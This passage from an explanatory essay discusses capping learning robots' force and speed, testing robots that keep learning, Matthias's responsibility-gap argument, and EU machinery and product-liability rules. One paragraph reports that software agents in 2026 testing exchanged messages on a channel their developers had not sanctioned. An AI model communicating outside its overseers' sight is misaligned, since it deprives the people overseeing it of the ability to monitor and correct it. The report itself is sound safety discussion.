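| Learning stops after three hours | Habits that would have formed later | Bad habits from the first three hours |

Limits on force and speed cap the energy the robot itself can put into an accident, but not the energy stored in its surroundings, such as the heat of a stove. A gentle push in the wrong place can therefore still start a fire. A barrier or a safer room can keep the robot away from some of these hazards.

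Combinations are hard to rule out one by one. With ten permitted actions there are 100,000 possible sequences of five.

Limits on physical quantities are safer than limits on the methods a designer expects the robot to use. If designers had tried to confine the six-legged robot by keeping its feet off the ground, it could have escaped on its elbows. A sturdy wall would have held it whether it walked on its feet or its elbows.

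Limits on a robot's movement do not restrict its communication either. In July 2026, software agents, not robots, exchanged messages during testing on a channel that their developers had not sanctioned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported this in August, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

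So the reply holds for hazards that depend on a quantity the makers can cap. Somebody still has to predict which quantities can hurt people and how the cap might fail, but that is usually much easier than predicting what a robot will learn. Sheth and colleagues accept part of the reply, since they recommend restricting a system's real-world actions while methods of oversight improve.

### Testing a robot that keeps learning

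Ronald and Sipper argued in 2001 that companies should test emergent designs more strictly than ordinary ones. Their evolved garbage robot has no theory comparable to the mail cart's geometry, so a company can gain confidence in it only through an "extremely rigorous testing regime". They suggested using their emergence test in risk reviews to identify products that contain emergent technology, whose testing the company should check stringently before approving production.

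They distinguish designs that are hard to produce from designs that behave oddly in use. A program that evolves ways of packing boxes may take very different times to finish, but anyone can inspect the packing before using it. A program that shares work between web servers may run well until the load becomes extreme. Strict testing matters most for the second kind, which usually includes a robot's behaviour, because nobody can inspect all of its movements in advance.

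Surprise is an awkward basis for requiring a safety review, because it can fade with experience even if the robots get no safer. A more stable criterion would be whether the controller can change after the robot is sold.

Suppose the garbage robot works for 1,000 nights in a representative range of offices without an accident. Its accident rate is then probably below 3 in 1,000 nights, since a robot with that rate would pass the test only about 5 percent of the time. But if the company sells 10,000 robots, that could still mean up to 30 accidents every night. If the company trains each robot separately, it also has to test enough of them to catch rare behaviours.

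The calculation assumes that the customer's robot behaves like the one in the test. If the robot goes on learning, this may be true only on the first day. The makers have three main options:

- They can stop the learning at release. The test results then continue to apply to the controller, though the customer's office may still differ from the test offices.
- They can let a copy learn separately and test each new version before installing it. The robot then adapts more slowly.
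- They can let every robot learn in use and test the learning process. For example, they could place 100 robots in different offices for six months and then test them all. This would show what six months of learning usually produces, but not what happens in the seventh month or in a very different office.

A machine that stops learning can no longer adapt to new conditions. In *The responsibility gap*, an article on who is responsible for what learning machines do, Matthias (2004) describes a 90-floor tower with 16 lifts. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the control program should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, then change again when the conference ends. A program that stopped learning when the building opened could not do this.

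Tests of physical limits stay valid longer than tests of learned behaviour. An engineer can send full-speed commands to the kitchen robot's motors and check that the circuit holds them to 0.3 metres per second. The result also applies to commands the robot hasn't learned to send yet, but only to motion the motors produce. If the family puts a ramp in the kitchen, the robot might learn to roll down it with its motors off, which could take it over the limit.

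### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument depends on the premise that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and have control, meaning that they can freely choose between alternatives in light of those facts.

The operating instructions for an ordinary machine specify what it will do, so an operator who uses it accordingly has control and takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to explode.

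Matthias then imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog from the Playground Experiment, that can change the way it walks. It discovers that galloping saves battery power by reducing friction with the ground. While galloping through the flat, it runs into a small child and injures him. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents told it to gallop.

The argument can be put as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for something they could not know about or control.
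2. A machine that learns in use acts partly on experience it gained after it left the factory.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control the particular actions that result.
4. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. In his account, programmers have lost control gradually. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct each mistake. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned just by reading its connections, and a network that learns in use may have changed by the time anyone has tested it. Programmers have even less control over a program produced by artificial evolution. If the machine also moves around on its own, its maker may not find out about a fault until much later.

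He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so some mistakes are part of how it works rather than defects. He also thinks society needs such machines, because simpler programs could not handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration.

### Whether the gap exists

An obvious reply to step 3 is that people are often responsible for harm they could foresee only in general terms, even though the maker of the galloping robot could not have predicted the particular collision. Someone who lights a bonfire near thatched houses in a strong wind is to blame for the fire that follows, even though nobody could have predicted which roof would burn first.

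AIBO's maker chose a method that lets the robot change its gait, and knew that the robot would be used around children. It could have foreseen that a robot free to experiment with its gait might start moving faster, and it could have capped the speed. The decision to use an unpredictable method was itself foreseeable and within the maker's control. The maker needs to predict only the kind of behaviour, not when it will appear.

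Matthias considers a version of this reply in a footnote about lifts. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning of its dangers, but calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. This concession closes much of the supposed gap. The maker deserves blame if selling the machine was unreasonable, and the harm was an accident if the sale was reasonable and the maker took proper precautions.

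People already know how to deal with accidents for which nobody is to blame. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. He says nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost.

He also rejects statistical predictions too quickly. He imagines knowing that 97 percent of lifts operate within 1 percent of their best possible performance, and objects that this does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But a manufacturer deciding whether to sell lifts needs to know how often they fail and how badly, and statistics over many lifts can provide that without a guarantee about each one.

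These replies do not completely close the responsibility gap. A maker may test a robot thoroughly, limit its speed and force, and still fail to foresee a kind of harm that nobody else would have foreseen either. Blaming the maker would then be unjust. Matthias expects such cases to become more common as learning machines spread. This is plausible, but he gives no figures.

Even when no one is to blame for what a robot does, someone can still have a duty to explain what happened, prevent a repetition and pay for the damage. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, so he concludes too quickly that a lack of blame is a problem for the whole system of liability. The law can make a manufacturer pay without finding that it did anything wrong.

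### What EU law requires

The EU has separate rules on how manufacturers must build machines and on who pays when a product does damage. The first are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which deals with machinery. Its consolidated text of May 2026 has specific requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour":

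- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules, including changes during learning, if these could lead to a hazardous situation.
- The software that performs safety functions must allow records of its safety-related decisions, and these have to be kept for a year.

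Most of these requirements limit the machine's behaviour rather than require anyone to predict it. The regulation does require a risk assessment that covers how the behaviour may evolve, but only for hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market and are part of its intended evolution. Protection against unforeseeable hazards therefore depends largely on the limits and on the ability to correct the machine.

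The requirement of a defined task is hard to apply to open-ended learning. A manufacturer could define the task very broadly, for example as "handling objects in the kitchen", but that would exclude little. The movement space is easier to define and check.

According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. The requirement applies only if the learned part performs a safety function. It would cover a learning program that detects people and stops a robot arm, but not one that only learns better ways to grasp cups.

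The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so it would not apply to many experimental robots in this field. It also excludes many household appliances, which come under other EU rules.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive sets out when a manufacturer must compensate people for damage. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

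Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

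This is close to the reply that choosing an unpredictable method is a foreseeable choice. The injured child's family would still have to show a defect, and the lack of a speed limit might be one. If technical complexity made a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court would have to presume one once the family had shown it was likely. The manufacturer could contest the presumption.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, and a manufacturer that can send updates to a robot retains control over it. If learning changes the robot enough to count legally as a substantial modification, the preamble treats the modified robot as newly put on the market. The usual ten-year limit on claims then starts again.

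Not all of Matthias's cases would lead to compensation under the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. An executive who misses a meeting because a lift leaves him waiting for half an hour could not claim, because he has suffered none of these.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the particular manufacturer knew, so the manufacturer has to show that the outcome was closer to unpredictable than merely unanticipated. This defence might not help the maker of the galloping robot, because anyone could have discovered that the robot had no speed limit, even if nobody could have predicted that it would gallop. Member states may remove the defence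 for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.
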